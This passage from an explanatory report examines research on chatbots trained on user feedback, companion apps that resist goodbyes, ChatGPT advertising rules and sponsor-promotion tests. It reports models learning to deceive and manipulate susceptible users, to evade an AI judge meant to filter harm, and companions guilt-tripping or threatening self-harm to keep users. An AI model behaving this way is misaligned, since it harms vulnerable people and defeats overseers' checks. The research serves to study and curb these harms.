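| All users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety data mixed into training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored slightly better on the tests than the original model. The test questions don't include notes about gullible people, so the model answered as it would answer most users. In a discussion under the forum post, one of the researchers suggested that companies could run such tests with each user's stored memory included, which would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour.

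The bottom row is the most worrying for a company that relies on these scores. The researchers had mixed widely used safety datasets into the training data, up to three quarters of it in some runs, to discourage the model from exploring harmful replies. The model got the best scores in the table, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting almost as much as before.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but not always. In therapy conversations, the judge was rejecting nearly all the harmful replies by the end. The model being trained still learned to produce them, apparently because mildly indulgent replies passed the judge and earned better ratings than firm ones, which pushed the model towards more indulgent replies. In booking help, the judge stopped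 the model from lying about bookings, so it learned to discourage users from booking instead. It told a user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole, since the incentive remains after each fix.

A company could also use a judge to block replies before users see them. This would have stopped most of the harm in therapy conversations. It would have worked less well in the booking and advice settings, where the judge often didn't detect anything wrong.

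### How far the result carries over to real products

The researchers wrote the susceptible users' preferences themselves. They instructed the rating model to reward harmful validation, and in the advice setting they arranged for people who took a risky step to enjoy it. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how many real people would behave like this. The researchers reply that the exact number hardly matters if a small minority is enough for a model to learn to target them. That is a reasonable defence of the mechanism, but it doesn't establish that real feedback is consistent enough for a model to learn from, since a real user in the same state of mind might click thumbs-up, thumbs-down or, most often, nothing.

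The Llama model's small size is less of a limitation than it looks, because harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many. However, those runs did not test whether the models targeted susceptible users. More capable models are probably better at working out what a user is like, but they may also have stronger safety training, so it's hard to say whether today's models would learn the same targeting.

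A bigger difference is that user ratings were the only reward in the main runs. OpenAI combines them with other reward signals, and companies now also train on material generated from written guidelines. The same behavior would emerge in a product only if these other signals and training were weak or missed the particular harm.

Williams and colleagues point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on Replika and Chai, two of the few platforms publicly known to have trained on forms of user feedback. That training may have contributed, but companion apps also attract more lonely users than most chatbots do, and there are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

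### Training on real users' reactions

A few months later, Meta trained models using feedback from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people leave on messages from the company's assistant, Meta AI. They chose hearts partly because users who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on real users.

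With a small weight on heart reactions, their rate rose by about 10%. With a larger weight, it rose by 28%, from roughly 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one, and safety scores also fell. The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

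This supports part of the earlier result. Training on real approval ratings pushes a model towards pleasing people in emotional conversations and works against safety, even when safety is rewarded separately. Meta's assistant also became more cheerful, which may have made it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained for warmth gave wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, and 11 points more often when the question included the user's belief.

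Meta's experiment also produced a behavior that no company would want, which was saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every message. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and this behavior appeared in the version trained most heavily to earn hearts.

The best evidence that real users reward harmful validation comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe distortion of beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher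 share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

This is close to what the 2024 simulation assumed, except that real users do give bad advice lower ratings if they find out in time. The ratings cover whole conversations and can't show how the same person would have rated a franker answer.

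Sharma and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that ordinary training would have the same effect. They tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, and the preference model picked the best. The share of harmful answers among those picked changed little as the number of answers to choose from grew. Training on such scores would push a model neither towards exploitation, as raw thumbs ratings might, nor away from it.

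*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) weakens the broader claim that user preferences make chatbots sycophantic in the first place. It followed openly documented models through each stage of their training and found that sycophancy arises mainly in the early stages, when a model learns from large amounts of text and from example answers. That puts more of the responsibility on developers' choice of data. The finding doesn't contradict the 2024 experiment, in which a mostly well-behaved model became harmful only after the researchers began retraining it on ratings.

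None of these later studies tests whether models target susceptible users. To test this, a company would have to train a model on real feedback and then send it the same request with different users' memories attached, as in the chef example. Meta and Anthropic both have the data to do this.

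## Companion apps that resist a user's goodbye

Companion apps tend to resist when a user says goodbye, whereas Meta's assistant, when trained to earn heart reactions, began saying goodbye for no reason. Someone who tells a companion app that they are going to bed may get the reply "You're leaving already?", or a hint that the chatbot has one more thing to tell them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how common such replies are, whether they work and how they might harm the company. A goodbye gives the company notice that a user is about to leave. A company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment, De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

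### How often people say goodbye

Most people close an app without saying goodbye. To find out whether they do the same with chatbots, the researchers searched three sets of real conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with a wellness app called Flourish, and in 12% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness.

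The rate rose above half in the longest conversations. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the researchers searched whole conversations and longer ones have more chances for a match. But if the rise is real, manipulative farewells mostly reach the people who talk to the chatbot most.

### The audit of six apps

In the audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye, and the researchers kept the reply. They repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps. Only the replies came from real products, although the paper's abstract calls these "1,200 real farewells". Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and agreed almost every time.

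| Tactic | Example | Replies per 1,000 from the five commercial apps |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Claiming to suffer from neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 79 |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| Making the user fear missing out | Offering to show a selfie | 58 |
| Holding the user back | Grabbing the user's arm in the story | 50 |
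| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 12 |

Some replies used more than one tactic. PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%), while Flourish had none.

Summaries of the audit disagree about the average rate of manipulative replies. The paper's results section gives 37.4%, which covers only the five commercial apps. Including Flourish, the sixth app, lowers it to 31%. The abstract of the Harvard working paper gives 43% for all six, which doesn't match the paper's own counts, and a later summary by De Freitas (2026), also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, gives "over one-third". The differences between apps matter more than the average. PolyBuzz and Talkie produced 62% of the manipulative replies, while the other three commercial apps had an average rate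 of 24%.

The audit can't show why the chatbots replied as they did. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random from huge catalogues, and a character with a jealous lover's personality will object to a goodbye whether or not the company wants it to. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, come from developers' instructions or are unintended. Chai has trained on user feedback, yet it had the lowest rate of the five, so that kind of training probably doesn't explain the pattern alone.

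### What Flourish can show

The researchers chose Flourish as a contrast. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, meaning its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit, and at the time the app had no ads or premium add-ons. They predicted that Flourish wouldn't manipulate users who were leaving, and it didn't in any of the 200 conversations. If it did so in even 1.5% of conversations, the audit would probably have caught at least one case.

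A companion app can therefore let users leave without resisting. But Flourish differs from most of the other apps in its legal form, its income, its focus on mental health and its single supportive character, and any of these could explain the result. Among the commercial apps, the rates don't closely follow sources of income either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carry ads, yet between them they have the two highest rates and the lowest of the commercial apps. A study that followed one app before and after it changed how it made money would give much better evidence about business models than the result from Flourish alone.

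Developers can already test whether a companion resists a user's goodbye. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests for companions, includes a scene in which a tired customer asks a bartender not to talk them into staying. In one published run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, playing the bartender, closed the customer's tab and wished them a safe walk home. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of AI assistants, is stricter and counts even "I'm always here for you" as a hook if the user hasn't asked for that kind of relationship.

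### Do manipulative farewells work?

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with American adults. The abstract reports 3,300 participants, although the final samples add up to 3,458. Only the second and third samples were nationally representative.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit (the researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye). Participants could then leave by pressing a button or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. They earned a small bonus for the extra time but didn't know about it in advance.

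In the third experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app and rated on a scale from 0 to 100 whether they would stop using it and whether its maker should be liable. The table combines the results of the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit | Company liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 58 |
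| "One more thing" before you go | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 64 |
| Holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 76 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 61 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 66 |
| Claiming to suffer from neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 76 |

The paper's best-known claim, that manipulation increases activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, comes from the first two rows. People who got the neutral farewell sent an average of 0.23 messages, so at least three quarters of them sent none. The hint about one more thing added 3.37 messages, more than 14 times that small baseline. In absolute terms, it kept people for another 82 seconds.

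If an app made 15 cents an hour from ads, those 82 seconds would bring in about a third of a cent. The practice could still be profitable across millions of goodbyes, or if it made people more likely to return or subscribe, but the experiment didn't follow anyone after the chat ended. Unlike ordinary users, the participants were doing a paid task and said goodbye because the software prompted them to, so none of them were giving up sleep to keep chatting.

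### Curiosity and anger

Participants rated their feelings after the chat. The hint about one more thing seems to have worked through curiosity, while the other tactics worked partly through anger. Angry participants sent more messages but didn't stay longer, which would fit if they were sending short replies to tell the chatbot off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why participants stayed.

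The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a chatbot's manipulative response to their goodbye. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One participant suggested talking again after 8 p.m., even though the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm.

The evidence that the replies changed behaviour is stronger than the evidence about feelings, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could only ask about feelings afterwards. The second experiment, with 1,160 people, strengthens the evidence about curiosity. After a 15-minute chat, the hint raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57. The hint kept people chatting just as long after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so its effect doesn't depend on an established bond.

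### The farewell that costs a company least

Claims of neglect and attempts to hold the user back made people much more likely to say they would quit. They also raised the average rating for whether the company deserved a lawsuit, from 17 for the neutral farewell to 31 and 37. The liability ratings in the table are harder to interpret, since people gave 58 out of 100 to a company whose chatbot had said "Okay. That's all for now." The ratings also come from ordinary people, who can't predict what a court would decide.

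The hint about one more thing did not significantly increase any of these risks. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. In the third experiment, though, people who read the exchange rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but didn't hold it against the company. A firm that weighs extra use against lost customers and lawsuits would therefore choose the hint.

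Yet the hint, or something like it, appeared in only 58 of the 1,000 commercial replies. Claims of neglect appeared in 79, although they kept people for the shortest time and put them off almost as much as being held back. This pattern looks more like a by-product of emotional characters that nobody had trained to accept a goodbye than the work of companies that had carefully tuned their farewells for profit. If so, the problem could get worse as companies start testing which farewells are profitable.

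### Coins, levels and paid messages

The commercial motive is easier to see in the parts of an app that developers design by hand. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues went through five popular companion apps screen by screen in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They opened accounts, bought in-app currency and subscriptions, followed the steps for cancelling, and stopped using each app for a day to see what notifications it would send.

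They recorded 276 dark patterns. Many are familiar from other apps, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X", and the researchers sometimes disagreed about where marketing ends and manipulation begins. Others depend on the user's relationship with the character:

- Replika, Linky and Paradot give the relationship a level. Certain actions raise it, and higher levels unlock features such as greater intimacy.
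- The same three apps pay users in-app currency for their first visit of the day. Linky hands it out on the subscription screen, so anyone who collects it sees the offer again.
- Paradot announces that the character is forming memories of the user, then asks for an upgrade when the user tries to read them.
- Replika displays the companion behind its subscription offers and has it express pleasure when the user buys it something.

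All five apps use in-app currency, which makes it harder to track real spending and leaves people with small balances they can't use up. Linky also sells random draws of cards of varying rarity, much like loot boxes in video games.

The researchers told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion replied "Wait, please don't go!", while Linky's and Replika's asked for a reason. HiWaifu's character walked away after a mildly reproachful message, and Paradot's sent a picture of its own blank face. The test used only one message per app, so it adds little to the audit beyond showing that companions on Linky and Nomi, which De Freitas and colleagues hadn't tested, questioned or resisted a departure.

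Message limits give an app a more direct way to profit from delaying a user's goodbye. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman said that her AI boyfriend would block her when they argued and that she had to win him back. This used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more. Three or four extra messages are worth more than a third of a cent to an app like this.

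Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users". Their interviews show what users experienced, but not what the developers intended. A quarrelsome character and a daily message limit would together cost a user the same amount even if different teams had added them for unrelated reasons. They also interviewed only 16 people, recruited partly from those who had posted about their relationships online. Six of the 16 had their relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so the behaviour isn't confined to companion apps.

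### Companions that seem to need care

Several interviewees felt responsible for their chatbot. When one woman said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him, the chatbot kept asking whether she meant it. A student complained to ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The student immediately asked what was worrying it.

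De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that such messages appeal to people's desire to help someone who seems distressed, which is separate from their desire for comfort from others when they are distressed themselves. A companion that appears lonely appeals to both desires, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. Karpas compares this to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy containing a digital creature that died if neglected, which owners looked after even though they knew it wasn't alive.

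The farewell experiments have given this theory little support so far. The message "I exist solely for you" produced the fewest extra messages of any tactic, and guilt explained none of the effect. De Freitas would answer that the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. He predicts that needy messages will work better on people who are already attached, and that feeling responsible for a chatbot will partly explain why some users see less of other people, but he has tested neither prediction.

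Users who are attached to a companion may find it harder to leave when it resists their goodbye. In a survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. A needy companion can also drive attached users away. When another woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion modelled on a mentally ill character from a book, it threatened to kill itself. This frightened her so much that she now hesitates to try an AI relationship again.

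### Relief from loneliness

Companions also help people, and some of the best evidence comes from De Freitas himself. In his earlier experiments with the same two co-authors and Stefano Puntoni, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. The relief recurred through a week of daily use but didn't build up from one session to the next. It is still worth having, but users have to keep coming back for it.

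Other trials that De Freitas reviews had mixed results. Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students without the app. In another trial, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In a survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. People can be wrong about what saved them, but a rule that made companions colder or harder to reach might take something important away from this group.

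Longer studies are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Those who kept up intense or intimate use spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being, though the associations were small. Use at the start of the year didn't directly predict well-being at the end. The researchers measured continued use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may have turned to the app more.

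A chatbot may displace human company even if it doesn't act like a friend. Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, report an experiment in which people gave up general AI assistants for two weeks and became slightly less lonely than a control group. Most had used the assistants mainly for productivity, and they asked other people for help instead. This makes it harder to blame the whole effect of companion apps on manipulative design.

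### Whether lonelier users are affected more

Lonely people could plausibly gain the most from a companion and also find it hardest to leave. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites earlier studies in which companions eased momentary loneliness, but heavy, dependent use could worsen it, especially for people with little human support. That evidence concerns prolonged use, whereas the farewell experiments compared tactics and conversation lengths. They did not compare lonely people with sociable ones, so they don't show how long lonely users stay after saying goodbye.

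The farewell experiments do show that a user doesn't have to be lonely for the tactics to work, since they worked on a general sample of adults. Some users may still be harmed more than others. Another minute with a chatbot matters little to most people, but someone who is trying to cut down may have to say goodbye several times every evening. De Freitas suspects that teenagers, and older people who have lost family members or pets, are especially susceptible to companions that seem to need them. The experiments recruited only adults, and the researchers list adolescents and emotionally attached users among the groups to study next.

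## Advertising in ChatGPT and the conversations it excludes

In October 2024 Sam Altman called ads in AI chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). Sixteen months later, ChatGPT began showing them. OpenAI promised to keep ads away from sensitive conversations, but it has revised its rules several times since, and ads can now appear in places the launch announcement ruled out.

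### From an American test to 89 countries

OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. At first, only logged-in adults on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan could see them. More expensive plans have no ads. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were next, and by 11 August OpenAI had launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) put the total at 89 countries in October.

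ChatGPT's annualised ad revenue rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion in August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*. In early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion figure is the better guide to yearly revenue, because the $3 billion figure extends an unusually good shopping period to a whole year. Revenue of $2 billion a year is about $1.70 for each weekly user.

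If revenue grew steadily between those dates, ads will bring in roughly $0.9 billion in 2026. In April OpenAI expected $2.5 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. A shortfall of that size gives the company a reason to find more advertisers and show ads beside more conversations. It has already signed deals with two advertising technology firms to fill unused ad space, The Information reported.

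### How an ad reaches a conversation

OpenAI's system turns a conversation into search queries and numerical representations, then looks for matching ads. A language model also interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. The ads then compete in a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. Both the bid and the ad's relevance determine which ad wins, and the winning advertiser pays only as much as it needed to beat the runner-up. OpenAI suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also describe the kinds of conversation they want their ads to appear beside.

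The winning ad appears under the answer with a label. OpenAI says ads run on separate systems from the chat model and never influence its answers. In experiments, by contrast, researchers told chatbots to promote a sponsor.

If personalisation is on, a user's past chats and memories can also affect which ad appears. If it is off, the user still sees ads matched to the current chat. OpenAI's placement rules cover the conversation in which an ad appears, but neither those rules nor its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, states whether a conversation about grief can influence the ad shown in a later conversation about a recipe.

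Advertisers see totals such as views, clicks, spending and purchases, but never the conversations. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that they can't see the search queries either, and that OpenAI has no plans to show them which prompts their ads appeared beside. This protects users' privacy, but a lender could still aim one group of ads at conversations about missed payments, put a tracking code in the links, and get a fair idea of what each visitor had been discussing. However, OpenAI doesn't guarantee that ads will appear in the conversations an advertiser describes, and at launch it promised guardrails against narrow targeting.

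OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it believes belong to someone under 18. It relies on the age a user gives and on a model that estimates age from signals such as the times of day a person uses ChatGPT and the topics they discuss. A teenager can still see ads if the model misclassifies them as an adult or if they use ChatGPT without logging in, although OpenAI says that ads shown to logged-out users are suitable for all audiences.

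Free users can also turn off ads if they accept fewer messages and tools. When they reach the lower limit, ChatGPT may offer them a choice between paying and turning ads back on. The heaviest users will face that choice most often. In the 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT, people who used ChatGPT more also scored higher on emotional dependence.

### The rules of 20 November

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last revised on 20 November, has separate rules for where ads can appear and who can advertise. OpenAI excludes three kinds of conversation as sensitive user contexts:

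- Unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including exclusive attachment or the displacement of human support.
- A sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, or significant mental distress in a specific person.
- Personal vulnerability in a real person, for example someone who is grieving, lonely, being coerced, upset about a relationship, without secure housing, or facing urgent legal trouble or serious financial hardship.

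OpenAI also bars ads beside suicidal crises and any discussion of gambling. The gambling rule is easier to apply because software only has to recognise the topic, whereas the rule on financial hardship requires it to judge how bad someone's situation is. OpenAI doesn't define "serious", "significant" or "unhealthy". Exclusion depends on whether a sensitive matter is central to the conversation and whether the user discloses a sensitive personal situation, so a passing reference doesn't necessarily rule out ads. Presenting the problem as fiction or as an educational question doesn't automatically make ads acceptable.

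OpenAI bars ads for gambling, dating apps and adult companion apps everywhere. It can approve American advertisers of credit cards, personal loans, mortgages and several other financial products case by case. Outside the United States, it prohibits financial ads unless it has approved them.

OpenAI also bars ads for debt settlement, in which a firm charges to negotiate with a customer's creditors. This is sensible, since those customers are already struggling to pay. But the same rule covers "debt assistance services", and another prohibits government bodies from advertising even public services. Someone with debts can therefore see an ad for another loan but not for a reputable debt adviser, although ChatGPT may still recommend one in its answer. The policy sets no maximum interest rate and doesn't mention payday loans, so whether borrowers see ads from expensive lenders depends on which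 advertisers OpenAI approves.

OpenAI may approve ads for minimally invasive cosmetic procedures, but it prohibits ads for health products that prey on body image or distress. An ad that is harmless when a user asks about prices could be cruel when the user has just confessed to self-loathing, so whether a permitted ad does harm depends largely on the placement rules.

### What has changed since the launch

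| 2026 | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| January | No ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" |
| April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocks ads by default; sensitive conversations still do |
| July | Clearer lists of the health and financial products that approved advertisers can promote |
| August | Licensed professionals can advertise legal services in the United States |
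| September | OpenAI can refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
| November | More detailed descriptions of the excluded conversations |

OpenAI calls the April change a "more precise approach", and there is a good case for it. Someone who asks what a deductible is or how to compare mortgages isn't necessarily vulnerable, and an ad might help them. The exclusions for distressed users have also become more specific. In June they covered "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys", while the November version names grief, loneliness and housing instability instead. Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* criticised the June terms as too loosely defined. Snyder works for the NAI, an industry body whose members include companies that sell ads in ChatGPT, so the criticism came from within the advertising industry.

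The other reading is that OpenAI is gradually loosening its rules as it needs more revenue. Regulated topics were off limits in January, but many were allowed three months later. The original promise is unchanged in the February launch post, which OpenAI has updated three times to announce new countries. The help page now has a narrower version, which excludes ads near "sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health, or politics". This version drops the word "regulated" and changes "health" to "personal health".

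Data from July confirm that ChatGPT now shows ads with prompts on medical topics. SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts and found ads on 28.7% of those about healthcare, compared with 25.9% overall, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The prompts were commercial queries, not people describing their own illnesses, so the figures don't show that OpenAI broke its rules. SE Ranking also found that about one ad in seven was no closer to its own prompt than to a random one, which suggests that ChatGPT still matches ads to prompts crudely.

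Both readings are partly right. OpenAI did loosen its promise about regulated topics, but its written protections for people in distress are at least as broad as before. Those protections are now harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could test a ban on ads beside financial advice by asking ChatGPT about mortgages, but testing the current rule would require knowing how OpenAI's software judges a person's circumstances.

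### A budget after a divorce

Suppose a woman in Ohio tells ChatGPT that her divorce has just come through and asks for help with a monthly budget. The current rules probably allow an ad in this conversation, because its subject is money and she mentions the divorce only in passing.

If she adds that she cries every night and has nobody to talk to, the rules clearly exclude the conversation from advertising, because her loneliness and distress have become central to it. They also exclude it if she is about to lose her home.

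Suppose she writes instead that legal fees have used up her savings, that she owes $9,000 on credit cards and that she can only make the minimum payments. OpenAI gives no test for serious financial hardship, such as missed payments or the ratio of debt to income, so whether her situation counts depends on its classifier.

The auction makes this case more worrying. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but a common method is to multiply each bid by a relevance score. In this invented example, a budgeting app bids $3 and a lender bids $5:

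| | Budgeting app | Personal loan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks only for a budget | 3 × 0.9 = 2.70 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.50 | App |
| She also mentions card debt | 3 × 0.9 = 2.70 | 5 × 0.8 = 4.00 | Lender, paying $3.38 a click |

Her debt makes her easier to harm and also makes the loan ad more relevant. A cheaper loan might help her, since card interest is often high, but whether she could repay it doesn't affect the auction. Only the exclusion for sensitive conversations would stop the lender from winning the auction.

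A company that uses such a classifier must also decide how certain it must be before it blocks an ad. If an ad earns *r* on average, and the company expects to lose *c* when it shows one to a distressed person, it makes the most money by showing the ad whenever the probability of distress is below *r/c*. At $4 a click and one click per hundred views, *r* is 4 cents. If the company estimates *c* at $1, the cutoff is a 4% chance of distress, and if it estimates *c* at 20 cents, the cutoff is 20%. More profitable ads also raise the cutoff. OpenAI may set its cutoff on different grounds, but companies are tempted to underestimate *c* because misplaced ads cost them little when nobody notices.

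Researchers could send ChatGPT the Ohio conversation with and without the card debt and count the ads. This test would be useful, but it wouldn't show how often the classifier misses distress in real conversations, because those are private. OpenAI says that it monitors ads, investigates misses and takes reports from users, but it doesn't give error rates in its policy. In October it announced work on "brand suitability" in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), but that term usually refers to the advertiser's interest in where its ads appear, which is not the same as the user's interest.

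### Other companies' choices

Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that presented advertising as a threat to the integrity of chatbot conversations, and said it would keep ads out of Claude. It also had a commercial reason to take this position, since the contrast with OpenAI helps it win customers. According to Neowin's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT in the U.S*, Anthropic planned to work on smaller models and might add cheaper subscriptions if users wanted them.

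xAI put ads in its chatbot Grok in August 2025, six months before OpenAI, as Gross and van Kolfschooten, in *Advertising to the distressed*, note. Google shows ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, but Coinlive's *OpenAI Launches Advertising Platform* reported during 2026 that the separate Gemini app had none yet.

Meta can profit from a conversation without putting an ad beside it. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's chats with Meta AI to personalise the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. It said it would exclude certain topics, including health, religion and politics, but it did not name loneliness or debt among them.

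Gross and van Kolfschooten accuse chatbot companies in general of turning users' distress into data for advertisers. They warn that someone who talks about insomnia might later see ads for sleep supplements, and someone unhappy with their body might see ads for cosmetic procedures. The privacy policies they quote don't fully support the accusation. Google's allows it to share non-identifying information with advertisers, but the passage from OpenAI's lists service providers, and the one from xAI's covers the company's own uses of data. Their scenarios also don't require a company to share data, because it can keep the conversation to itself and choose the ad, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT.

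### The argument from free access

OpenAI's main defence is that ads let people use better AI without paying for it. Altman wrote that many people want to use AI heavily but "don't want to pay", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. Friar told the World Economic Forum that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, not just "humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). This argument is serious because people in financial trouble are among those least able to afford a subscription.

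Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the tests began, acknowledged in the New York Times that ads are not wrong in themselves. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but feared that the income would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules later. The April revision fits her prediction on regulated topics, but the written rules on distressed users have so far remained in place.

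The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a language model can recognise every sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. OpenAI could reduce that problem by blocking ads whenever there is any sign of distress, though this would also block many harmless ads. If it lost a tenth of its advertising income this way, that would be about $200 million a year at the pace before the holidays, or half a percent of OpenAI's total revenue at its August rate. Even if OpenAI needs advertising to fund free access, it probably doesn't need to show ads in doubtful cases.

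OpenAI's evidence that users are content is of little use for judging those cases. In March it reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Both results describe users as a whole, so they could be just as good even if ads harmed a small number of distressed people. Someone in debt may also leave a loan ad on the screen because the offer is tempting, so a low dismissal rate is not reassuring about them.

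## Tests of chatbots told to promote sponsors, including payday lenders

OpenAI says that ads never change ChatGPT's answers. In 2026 researchers tested how chatbots behave when they are told to promote a company's sponsors. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, and nobody has shown that any AI provider uses anything similar. But every business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model writes its own hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, and a travel site or loan broker could easily add a line about sponsors.

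### A flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking website. The system prompt asked the model to favour three sponsoring airlines. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model was shown two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699, so if the model steered the customer to the sponsored flight, the customer would pay at least $500 more for a similar schedule.

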